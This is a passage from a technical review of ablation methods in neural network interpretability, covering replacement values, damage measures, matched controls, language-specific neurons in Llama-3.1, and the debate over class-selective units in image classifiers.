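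Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed setting each removed unit to its most common value. Most of the units they plotted had values centred on zero, but a minority did not, and some had two peaks, neither at zero. When they removed a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, a language model, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 51% with the most common value, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. Resampling lowered it to between 18% and 27%, though they drew the replacement values from random or machine-generated text, which is harsher than drawing them from ordinary inputs. In an image model, the first three methods did about equally well.

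No single replacement value does the least damage in every network. In image networks, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, possibly because units that turn negative sums into zero often output zero anyway. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tried both on models that score a chatbot's answers, and chose zero because the mean gave more variable results.

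A more aggressive option is to push the units past their normal values. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, compute a target direction $v$ as a difference of means and subtract a multiple of it from the selected units:

$$a' = a - \lambda v$$

The units still vary with the input after this intervention, but from a starting point further from the target. None of their information is deleted, so this isn't strictly an ablation. If $\lambda$ is large, the experiment tests whether the units can suppress the target, but the network might not need them.

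The right replacement value is rarely obvious, so the researcher should repeat the test with at least two. A comparison that holds across different replacements is much more reliable than any single measurement. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the top 0.1% of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter model with three replacements: zero, the mean, and the activation from a paired input with a different answer. The activation from the paired input did the most damage, as the researchers expected, because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. With all three, removing the neurons selected for a domain reduced performance in that domain more than removing neurons selected for other domains.

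### How many units, and at which tokens

Removing too few units may leave enough of the target for the network to work normally, while removing too many damages everything. Removing a fixed percentage is common, but it ignores how the target is spread over the units. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) instead ranks the neurons in each layer by their contribution to a pattern and removes the largest contributors until they account for about half of the pattern's weight, so the number removed depends on the pattern. According to the study, some answers survive because the other half of the pattern remains, and the removal also takes away part of every other pattern that relies on the same large contributors.

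In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights instead of units, choosing the 1% in each component of each layer that mattered most across languages. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model this damaged fails at nearly everything, so its failure at any one task is no evidence that the removed weights have a specific role in that task.

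Removing different numbers of units and plotting the damage against the number removed is better than relying on a single number. If on-target damage rises early while off-target damage stays flat, a range of numbers will support the same conclusion. If both rise together from the start, the effect is not specific at any number.

In a language model, each unit has a separate activation at every token, so the researcher also has to choose at which tokens to remove it. Suppose she ranks units by their activations at the last token of "The capital of France is". Removing them only there tests whether the model uses them at that token. But attention heads may already have carried the relevant information forward from "France", so a null result doesn't rule out that the same units mattered earlier. Removing them at every token covers both cases but disturbs the model more.

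The first token is often an attention sink, meaning that many attention heads attend to it when no other token holds useful information. Interfering with it can disrupt the whole model, so *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) ablates its neurons at every position except the first.

### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand but also the coarsest, because it depends only on which answer is most probable. If ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.50 and raises that of its nearest rival to 0.40, the model still answers correctly and accuracy does not change. On another question, the right answer might fall only from 0.35 to 0.30 while a rival rises from 0.34 to 0.36, and this smaller change counts as a full error.

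The change in log-probability registers both, as 0.59 and 0.15. Averaged over the tokens of a text, it is the rise in the model's loss. But it can be large when the model's answers hardly change, or when only one word becomes very improbable. The rank of the right answer among all possible answers lies between these measures. It ignores changes in confidence that don't affect the order, and it shows whether the right answer came second or five-thousandth. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no verdict still has to choose a cut-off. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) treats a token as recovered if its rank after the ablation is at most twice its original rank, so a token that falls from 50th to 90th counts as recovered.

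A researcher has to use the same measure of damage for the target task and the other tasks, because a 5-point drop in bird accuracy can't be directly compared with a 0.1 rise in overall loss. Dividing on-target by off-target damage gives a single score, but that score is erratic when off-target damage is close to zero. For the same on-target damage, a change in off-target damage from 0.001 to 0.004 cuts the score to a quarter. The results should therefore report on-target and off-target damage separately.

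### Three meanings of "neighbour"

Units can be close to the selected ones in rank, in behaviour or in physical position.

The natural first comparison is with the units next in the ranking. If ranks 1 to 50 matter and ranks 51 to 100 do not, the similarity score separates important units from unimportant ones, with a boundary somewhere near rank 50. If both groups matter, either the first cut-off was too strict or there is no boundary.

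Units close in activation space behave like the selected ones on ordinary inputs, though they may match the target less well. Suppose the selected units respond to birds and a neighbouring group responds to sky, and the two are active together in most photographs. If removing the sky units hurts bird recognition as much as removing the bird units does, the network may be relying on the background or on some property the two groups share. If it does much less harm, the network depends on something specific to the bird units. The two groups may also be redundant, both representing birds, so harm from removing the neighbours doesn't refute the claim about the selected units.

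Physical adjacency is the comparison Lashley made in rats, and in an ordinary artificial layer it has no counterpart. A unit's number is only a label. The researcher can swap unit 7 with unit 3,000, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network computes exactly what it did before. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units of a layer, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights before and after it, and $f$ acts on each unit separately, then

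$$W_2 P^{\top} f(P W_1 x) = W_2 f(W_1 x)$$

because reordering before $f$ is the same as reordering after it, and $P^{\top}$ then undoes the change. A layer of 50 units has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ equivalent orders. Training has no reason to prefer one that puts similar units side by side. In a convolutional network, positions within the image do have a layout, but the numbering of the channels doesn't.

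In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), Lillian, Meyes and Meisen studied a network that steered a robot as it guided a metal loop along a bent wire. They divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of what they called spatially adjacent neurons and removed one group at a time. Each removal shifted the robot's movement in a consistent direction, and they concluded that the network showed localisation of function. But that layer is one of the fully connected layers after the convolutions, where adjacency has no meaning, and they acknowledged that the split might be arbitrary. The ten groups were in effect random samples. If a few neurons have strong effects, some groups will contain them however the layer is divided. Repeating the experiment with the neurons shuffled into ten new groups would have tested whether the original groups differed from random ones.

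Adjacency does mean something in topographic models, which training has forced to arrange their units like brain tissue. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, gave the units of a language model positions on a two-dimensional sheet and rewarded the model for making nearby units respond alike. AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the idea to a model that handles images, sound and text on one sheet. Its spatial loss is

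$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{corr}(\{r_{ij}\}, \{d_{ij}\})\right), \qquad d_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \|s_i - s_j\|_\infty}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the activations of units $i$ and $j$, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their positions. The loss is lowest when the closest pairs are also the most correlated. Compact patches of units selective for faces, scenes and objects formed on the sheet, although nobody had supplied category labels.

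The researchers then suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units by subtracting a multiple of the face direction. Face identification fell almost to zero, while the model kept most of its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the patches for those other categories left face identification nearly intact. Together, these results are good evidence that the face patch has a special role, although this kind of suppression can do more than remove information. Because the comparison patches were selective for other categories, the experiment doesn't show whether units next to the face patch also matter for identifying faces. Suppressing a ring of units just outside the patch would test that.

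Topography also makes the loss of some units less harmful. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) removed half the units in chosen regions of an image network. The network tolerated losses in its periphery, where neighbouring units responded to similar features, but not in the region for the centre of the visual field, where neighbouring units responded to more varied features.

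### Reading successive bands

Comparing units by rank is most informative when the researcher removes several bands in turn, restoring each before removing the next. In the invented example below, each band contains 50 units and the numbers are percentage points of bird accuracy lost.

| Units removed | Cliff | Slope | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–50 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Ranks 51–100 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
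| Ranks 101–150 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 random units | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cliff suggests that the network depends on a small group of units and that the ranking placed them at the top, since removing ranks 51 to 150 does no more harm than removing random units. The group could be much smaller than 50. A single unit might account for the whole 12-point loss, which she could check by testing narrower bands. Lower-ranked units might also matter only when the top units are gone. To test this, she can remove ranks 1 to 100 together. A loss of about 13 points would mean that the second band adds little, whereas a loss of 25 would mean that it had been compensating for the first. The table also contains no off-target results, so the top 50 units could be important for everything.

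The slope suggests that the score tracks importance but that there is no clear cutoff. The third band's effect is still well above random, so she should continue until a band's effect falls to 1 point. Distributed encoding would produce this pattern, but so would localised encoding with a poor similarity score, which scatters a few important units down the ranking. Ranking by a different score can help separate these explanations, because a better score should steepen the slope if only a few units are important.

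The flat pattern is the hardest to interpret. Removing any of the three bands does twice the damage of removing random units, so the ranking may have found a large population of units that contribute equally, in which case a higher rank within that population doesn't indicate greater importance. Redundancy could also hide the importance of every band, as could self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the loss. The excess damage may also be noise, since a loss of 2 points is unremarkable if removing different random sets causes losses anywhere from 0 to 3 points.

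### Controls, from weak to strong

The last row of that table depends on which random units the researcher draws. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses the simplest control, which is to suppress an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same way. This rules out the possibility that suppressing any set of neurons of that size would have done the same harm.

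One random set is not enough for comparison, because the damage varies widely from set to set. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) selected neurons for each of 16 targets in a language model and compared them with 320 random sets of the same size. A few random sets contained neurons that the whole model relied on, and the spread in damage kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. Removing the selected neurons did more damage than removing any of the random sets for only 2 of the 16 targets early in training, and for 8 by the end. The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence for one target can be, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/4 with three sets and 1/321 with 320.

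A random draw from the whole network may also come mostly from layers that matter less. The next control draws random units from the same type of component, matching the number removed from each layer. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) used this kind of control for a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse, drawing random neurons separately within each type of component. In another test in the paper, removing the neurons with the largest weights hurt the model but did not make it collapse.

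Selected units may still be more or less active than other units in their layer. Ranking methods often favour units with large activations, and replacing a large activation disturbs the network more. A displacement-matched control moves unselected units by the same amount as the selected ones. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until the total change in the residual stream has about the same length as the change from the selected features. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which removes individual weights, sorts the weights in each matrix into ten bins by size and draws the same number of control weights from each bin.

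Some effects remain under this control. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* paired each selected feature with five random ones that had similar activations at the same token positions. Ablating the selected features did more harm than ablating the random ones, even in the quarter of cases with the smallest activations, so activation size alone can't explain the result.

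Other effects shrink or disappear when the comparison units are matched on a different property. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that removing one attention head from Gemma 4 31B, a language model, did 2.8 times the damage of removing heads matched for the size of their activations, but only 1.2 times the damage of removing heads matched for the size of their output weights. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a similar case. When the researchers disturbed one exceptionally large coordinate of the residual stream, the model pulled it back towards its usual value more strongly than it did a random coordinate with a disturbance of matched norm. When they matched the scale of the activations as well, other large coordinates behaved in much the same way. A matched comparison is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which property she matched.

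The most demanding control removes the selected units' neighbours in activation space, meaning unselected units whose activations are correlated with theirs. If the neighbours are also matched for layer and displacement, they differ from the selected units mainly in matching the target less closely. This control is also the most likely to fail even when the selected units do carry the target, because correlated units may carry it too.

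### Language neurons in Llama-3.1

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a study from September 2026, combines several of these choices. It looked for MLP neurons specific to English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Japanese. An earlier score, LAPE, counts how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each language and favours neurons that are positive in only a few. It misses a neuron that is slightly negative in English and clearly negative everywhere else. The new method compares whole distributions:

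$$S[k, k'] = \int \min\left(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\right) dv$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the distribution of the neuron's activation on text in language $k$. The overlap is 1 if the distributions for two languages are identical and 0 if they share no values. For each neuron, the method splits the seven languages into the two groups that overlap least and takes the smaller group as the neuron's target. It keeps the neurons with the cleanest splits, about 1% of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of languages.

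The researchers ablated a language's neurons by setting each to its mean activation over the other languages. On held-out Wikipedia text, ablating the neurons chosen by the new method raised the target language's loss by 4.9 times as much per neuron, on average, as ablating those chosen by LAPE. A per-neuron average tends to favour the smaller set if damage levels off as sets grow, and LAPE's set was the larger, with 4,587 neurons. But ablating the neurons that only the new method had picked also did more damage to the target language, and less to other languages, than ablating those that only LAPE had picked, even though there were fewer of them. The average rises in loss were 0.295 in the target language and 0.004 in the others for the new method's neurons, compared with 0.103 and 0.021 for LAPE's. This comparison is close to a test against neighbours in activation space.

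For the displacement-matched control, the researchers drew random unselected neurons, matching the number of selected neurons in each layer. They moved each one from its usual value in the target language by as many standard deviations as the selected neurons had moved. The table gives the rise in loss on the target language.

| Target | Selected neurons | Set to zero | Set to the mean of other languages | Random neurons, same displacement |
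|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 | 0.010 |
| Chinese | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| French | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 | 0.021 |
| Spanish | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 | 0.014 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 | 0.007 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 | 0.028 |
| Japanese | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 | 0.010 |

On average, the control did about 1% of the damage (0.013 against 1.198), and it hurt other languages as much as the target. Halving the displacement changed little. The distance moved therefore can't account for the effect. The control used only three random draws, and it matched displacement in standard deviations but didn't match the neurons' output weights. These limitations are unlikely to explain a ninety-fold gap.

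The English row is harder to interpret. Each neuron in this model multiplies two signals, and the researchers replaced the first. Setting it to zero makes the product zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Removing all 188 English neurons this way barely affected performance on English text. According to the study, these neurons are normally close to zero on English and higher on other languages, so setting them to zero changes them little, while setting them to their mean on the other languages changes them more.

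That explanation is plausible, but it changes what the result means. Both replacements are constants, so both delete whatever the neurons carried about the particular text. Li and Janson's argument then implies that nearly all of the 1.466 is spoofing. The model can predict English without any contribution from these neurons, but it does badly when they behave as they would on another language. In a separate experiment, the researchers started from English text, set the English neurons with negative averages to their non-English level, and set the neurons of another language to that language's usual level. The model continued in the other language about 75% of the time. Both results suggest that the neurons help switch between languages rather than hold knowledge of English.

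The same may be partly true of French and Spanish, where setting the neurons to zero did far less harm than setting them to the mean. The study describes the two replacements as relatively similar outside English, but its figures for these two languages differ by factors of 4 and 11. One possible reason is that 1 or 2% of their neurons have the English profile, with a negative average in the target language. Among the languages with substantial damage, the two replacements had the most similar effects in Indonesian, where that share rounds to zero.

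Set size mattered less. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, relaxing the cut-off from 1% to 5% raised the average on-target loss from removing single-language neurons only from 1.40 to 1.64, while off-target damage stayed below 0.02. Most of the effect came from the top-ranked neurons, which resembles the cliff. But each larger set included the smaller ones, so lower-ranked neurons might have looked more important if the researchers had removed them alone.

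The choice of measure mattered more. The loss rose by 1.2 on average, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell to about 30% of its former value. But on a multiple-choice reading test in the target language, where guessing gives 25%, Llama's accuracy fell by only 4.9 points from an average of 47%. Accuracy in the other languages hardly changed, so the damage was specific to the target language by both measures, but it looked severe only when measured by the loss.

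Chinese seemed to be an exception, because ablating its 27 neurons did almost no damage. The method had assigned 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese to groups of languages, most often Chinese together with Japanese, which the researchers attribute to the characters the two languages share. When they took that pair as the target and ablated its 232 neurons, the loss rose by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The neurons fail the test if the target is Chinese alone, because the harm to Japanese is then off-target damage, but the same harm is evidence for them if the target is the pair.

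## What the test found in image classifiers

Image classifiers suit the test because every photograph has one correct label and a researcher can count errors class by class. Between 2018 and 2023, several research teams used them to debate whether a network needs its most selective units. The teams often disagreed because some measured damage to all classes together while others measured damage to one class, and because some removed single units while others removed groups of units.

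### Selectivity and overall loss

The dispute began in 2018 with Morcos and colleagues, who tested three networks. The first was a small fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It classified MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The third was a 50-layer ResNet, a convolutional network whose blocks add their results to a running total, much as a transformer's do. It classified ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the loss rose over the whole test set, and compared that rise with the unit's selectivity index.

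If a network relies on its selective units, removing a more selective unit should do more damage. In the digit network, Spearman's rank correlation between selectivity and damage, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.095, and many highly selective units did very little damage when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Mutual information did not predict the damage any better.

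The same study linked reliance on single units to memorisation. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them, its accuracy fell faster as they removed units in random order than it did with correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining a network through such units could be misleading. They measured selectivity only for whole classes, and left open whether the result would hold for simpler features.

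But overall loss is a poor measure of whether a network encodes one class locally. Suppose one unit in the ImageNet network responds only to robins, and removing it makes the network misclassify every robin but no other image. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 points, because robins are one class in a thousand. A second unit helps a little with every class, and removing it lowers accuracy on each by 1 point, so overall accuracy also falls by 1 point. By this measure the unselective unit is at least ten times as important, and selectivity is negatively related to damage, even though the network has a perfectly localised robin unit.

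### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) raised this objection later the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They tested AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

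The worst of 365 results will look bad after almost any disturbance, simply because there are so many chances for a large fall. Zhou and colleagues therefore needed a comparison with the same bias, and they used random directions in the layer's activation space. If $r$ is a vector of length 1, removing its direction from the activations $a$ gives

$$a' = a - (r \cdot a)\,r$$

When $r$ points along a single unit's axis, removing it sets that unit to zero. When $r$ comes from a random rotation of the axes, removing it takes away a small part of every unit. In both AlexNet and the ResNet, removing a unit harmed its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction harmed its own. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

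This is a fair control for the amount of disturbance. A full set of rotated directions has the same total squared activation as the units, so the average squared disturbance is equal. Activation size varies more across single units than across random directions, so a few very active units might account for part of the gap. Still, the result is good evidence that some information about particular classes is aligned with the network's individual units.

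Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would harm most. They fitted it on three copies of the network and tested it on two others, where it was right for 38% of units. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so selectivity carries information about a unit's role. But because the prediction was wrong for most units, a researcher who ranked units by their selectivity for bedrooms would also pick up units that mainly matter for other classes.

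They also looked for the units that matter most to each class by repeatedly removing whichever unit lowered that class's accuracy the most. Removing five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. This shows that a large part of the network's ability to recognise a class can depend on about ten units of one layer. It doesn't test selectivity, because the procedure chooses units by their effect on accuracy.

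Barrett and Morcos, who had both worked on the original study, responded in a review written with Macke. They accepted that a unit's selectivity is related to the largest loss that ablating it causes in any one class, but pointed out that the correlation is weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Zhou and colleagues had confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, and both sides found that it is weakly related to damage to single classes.

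The training method also affects how much a single unit matters. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread during training, made units less selective and networks more robust to their removal. Zhou and colleagues found that it reduced the harm that removing a unit did to the class it affected most. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced that harm even more when they applied it to the fifth layer, but units in the fourth layer became more important to single classes. A finding that "bedroom" is localised in one layer may therefore depend on the training method.

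### Layers, and units that back each other up

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) objected that redundancy can hide the effect of removing a single unit. They ranked the units of small fully connected networks and removed them one after another, without restoring any. They averaged the results over 50 networks in each setting for digits and pictures of clothing, and over 35 for CIFAR-10.

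One of their scores is a version of selectivity from information theory:

$$\max_{y}\; D_{KL}\big(P(T \mid Y = y)\,\|\,P(T)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the class and $T$ records only whether the unit is active. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the score is high for a unit that behaves very differently on one class than in general. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active on every bird and on nothing else scores 3.3 bits, while one that is active on five of the classes scores 1 bit. But the second unit has higher mutual information with the class, 1 bit compared with 0.47, because its activity narrows down the class of a typical photograph more.

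When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together and removed them cumulatively, the results supported the finding of Morcos and colleagues. In the digit networks, removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. The relationship reversed when they ranked and removed units separately within each layer. Mutual information and selectivity then both predicted damage, at least in networks that set negative sums to zero. Amjad and colleagues attribute the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

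| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 6 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 8 points |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 3 points |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage. But across all four units, removing the two most selective does the least damage, because both are in the layer where selectivity is higher and removal does less damage. In real networks too, selectivity generally rises with depth, and Morcos and colleagues had found that removal does more damage in early layers. Ranking the whole network by selectivity therefore puts mostly first-layer units at the bottom, and removing units from the bottom up soon empties the layer on which all the others depend.

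Simpson's paradox can't be the full explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also found no positive relationship when they looked at each layer of their two convolutional networks separately. The remaining difference may come from the cumulative removal, which keeps redundant units from compensating for one another, or from the much smaller and simpler networks that Amjad and colleagues used.

The digit classifier studied by Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* shows direct evidence of redundancy. Its first hidden layer has only 20 units, so they could remove each unit and then each pair. When they removed one particular pair, the network misclassified more than half of all sixes, although it had recognised those same sixes after losing either unit alone.

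The results of removing single units from that network also fit the arithmetic of the robin unit. The most damaging removal lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points because it ruined the recognition of four digits (1, 4, 7 and 9). Removing a unit that mattered almost exclusively for the digit 1 lowered overall accuracy by only 11.6 points. Removing a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved the recognition of fives by 5.7 points.

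A later study of small convolutional networks, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020), compared three properties of every unit: how active it is on a class, how selective it is for that class, and how much removing it harms performance on that class. The most selective units were often not the most active, and neither property was enough to identify the units whose removal did the harm. The study did not test whether activity and selectivity together would predict the harm better than either alone.

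### Sixteen groups of units

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested the combination on four networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They used 50 classes for AlexNet, with 2,500 photographs in all, and eight classes for the other three networks.

For each unit they computed its mean activation on the target class, $t$, and on a random sample of other classes, $o$. From these they formed two scores:

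$$\text{selectivity} \propto t - o, \qquad \text{magnitude} \propto t + o$$

Then, within each layer, they divided the units into four strips by selectivity and each strip into four parts by magnitude. This gives a 4 by 4 grid of groups, each with the same number of units. Units in adjacent groups behave similarly, so they could systematically compare selected units with their neighbours.

They trained a linear probe to recognise the target class from each group's activations alone. Separately, they set every unit in the group to zero and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. If "bookcase" falls from first to 40th for a photograph of a bookcase, the rank deficit is 39. A group's score is its average rank deficit over the photographs of the target class.

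In AlexNet and VGG16, ablating the most selective and most active group of units did far more damage than ablating neighboring groups, and few other groups contributed much. The researchers describe the change from one group to the next as discontinuous rather than graded, which is the cliff pattern. Ablating the same group also did the most damage in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, but other groups mattered there too. In MobileNetV2, groups with high magnitude were consistently important.

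Hayne and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may explain the difference. They name MobileNetV2 and VGG16 as the networks that use it, but this is probably a slip, since the standard VGG16 does not use it and ResNet101 does. With ResNet101 in place of VGG16, the explanation fits the results and agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found.

The damage also varied greatly between classes. For bookcases, removing the most selective and active group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places on average. For the junco, a small bird, no removal in any layer lowered it by more than 60 places, and the most damaging one was in the second-to-last layer. The network may depend on a small group of units for bookcases but recognise juncos in a more distributed or redundant way. A result for one class is weak evidence about another, even in the same network.

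The linear probes were most accurate when they used units much more active on the target class than on others, or units much less active on it. Removing the less active units had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Hayne and colleagues concluded that linear probes succeed partly because the units they use overlap with those that affect the network's performance, and that methods built on probes may pick out directions that have little effect on it.

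That conclusion is right as a warning about probes, but the experiment exaggerates the mismatch. Suppose a unit is active on most photographs but outputs zero on photographs of juncos. A probe can use that zero to recognise a junco, but setting the unit to zero changes nothing on those photographs. The network may well use the unit to rule juncos out, in which case removing it would make the network label other photographs as juncos. The rank deficit would miss this because it counts only photographs of juncos. A better test of whether the network uses the group would replace each unit's activation with its mean over all photographs and also count false positives.

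Setting units to zero also complicates the main finding. The two scores add up to $t$, so the most selective and most active units tend to be the ones with the highest activation on the target class. Removing them therefore disturbs the layer more on photographs of that class than removing any other group does. The groups have equal numbers of units, but no control matched them for the size of the disturbance. The cliff in AlexNet and VGG16 might come from units specific to bookcases, from the amount of activation removed, or from both. It would also help to know how much removing the bookcase group harms other classes, which the rank deficit for bookcases does not measure.

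Even so, the grid helps explain the earlier disagreement. Hayne and colleagues point out that the index Morcos and colleagues used ignores scale, so it mixes barely active units with very active ones, which would hide a strong effect among the active units.

### Training networks with less selectivity

All these experiments removed units from finished networks, so they leave open whether a network has to develop selective units in the first place.

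With retraining, VGG-19, a 19-layer network, could learn to do nearly as well without channels it had relied on. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the channels from each of two important layers, in separate runs, and then trained the damaged networks further. After one pass through the training images, the share of photographs with the right class among the top five guesses was within one percentage point of its original value. In a longer experiment, they alternated removal and retraining until only about 20% of a layer's channels were left, and the network still recovered to within 4 points.

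Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, controlled selectivity from the start of training. They added the average selectivity index of the network's units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the loss that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Training penalises selective units when $\alpha$ is negative and rewards them when it is positive. The output layer is exempt because its units have to be selective for the network to name a class. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. Tiny ImageNet, which appears in the table, is a smaller version of ImageNet.

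| Network | Photographs | Selectivity reduced by a factor of | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | −2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly at the smallest reward tested and dropped from about 52% to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

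A network could satisfy the penalty without losing any selectivity by spreading a "bird" signal over many units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them is. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. They recovered less selectivity from networks trained with a stronger penalty, so training had removed much of it rather than only spreading it across units. The exception was the final two convolutional layers, where the recoverable selectivity was about the same whatever the penalty. These networks seem to have kept class-selective directions near the output even when training discouraged selective units.

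These results are strong evidence that a classifier can work well without developing class-selective units. They are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks use such units once they have them. The results concern only selectivity for classes. A unit that detects fur responds to many kinds of animal, so it has a low selectivity index and the penalty has little effect on it.

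### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why training produces so many class-selective units if networks can do without them. They followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes through all the training images) on ImageNet, grouping the layers into four successive modules. Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

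They repeated the removal test at different points in training. Each time, they removed a module's units cumulatively, starting with the most selective, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing units in random order. In the first and third modules, removing selective units reduced accuracy more in the early epochs than later, while the effect of random removal hardly changed. This pattern was less clear in the second module.

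Class-selective units were more important early in training than later, but they were still less important than average. In the first three modules, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch. Removing selective units did more damage only in the last module, where it did so throughout training. The test therefore gives opposite answers in different layers of a finished network.

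Ranadive and colleagues then used Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to test whether the early rise in selectivity matters for learning. They applied a strong penalty ($\alpha = -20$) to the first three modules. When they applied it from the start, the network ended with clearly lower accuracy. When they switched it on after five epochs, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty, and in later runs waiting a single epoch was enough. Networks that had the penalty only for the first few epochs took 20 epochs or more to recover. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

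The researchers propose that early in training the network behaves almost like a linear function, so all its layers can learn the same crude signals for each class at the same time. On this view, many class-selective units in the early layers of a trained network are left over from a stage when they were useful. The activations of early and late layers were very similar in the first epochs and much less so afterwards, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. The researchers say they do not yet know how early selectivity helps.

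All the networks in this dispute were convolutional or fully connected, so the results are only indirect evidence about vision transformers, which process images with attention heads and MLPs. The networks were also trained normally, without the spatial loss that produced the face patch in AlKhamissi and colleagues' 2026 model.

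## What the test found in language models

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so a researcher who wants to rank its units has to supply the target. Since 2024, several groups have borrowed the functional localiser from brain imaging. To find the part of a brain that deals with faces, an experimenter shows a volunteer faces and other objects, and marks the tissue that responds more to the faces. The same comparison works on a model's units, and researchers have tried it, or something close to it, on targets ranging from language in general to a single person, Barack Obama.

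### Sentences against non-words

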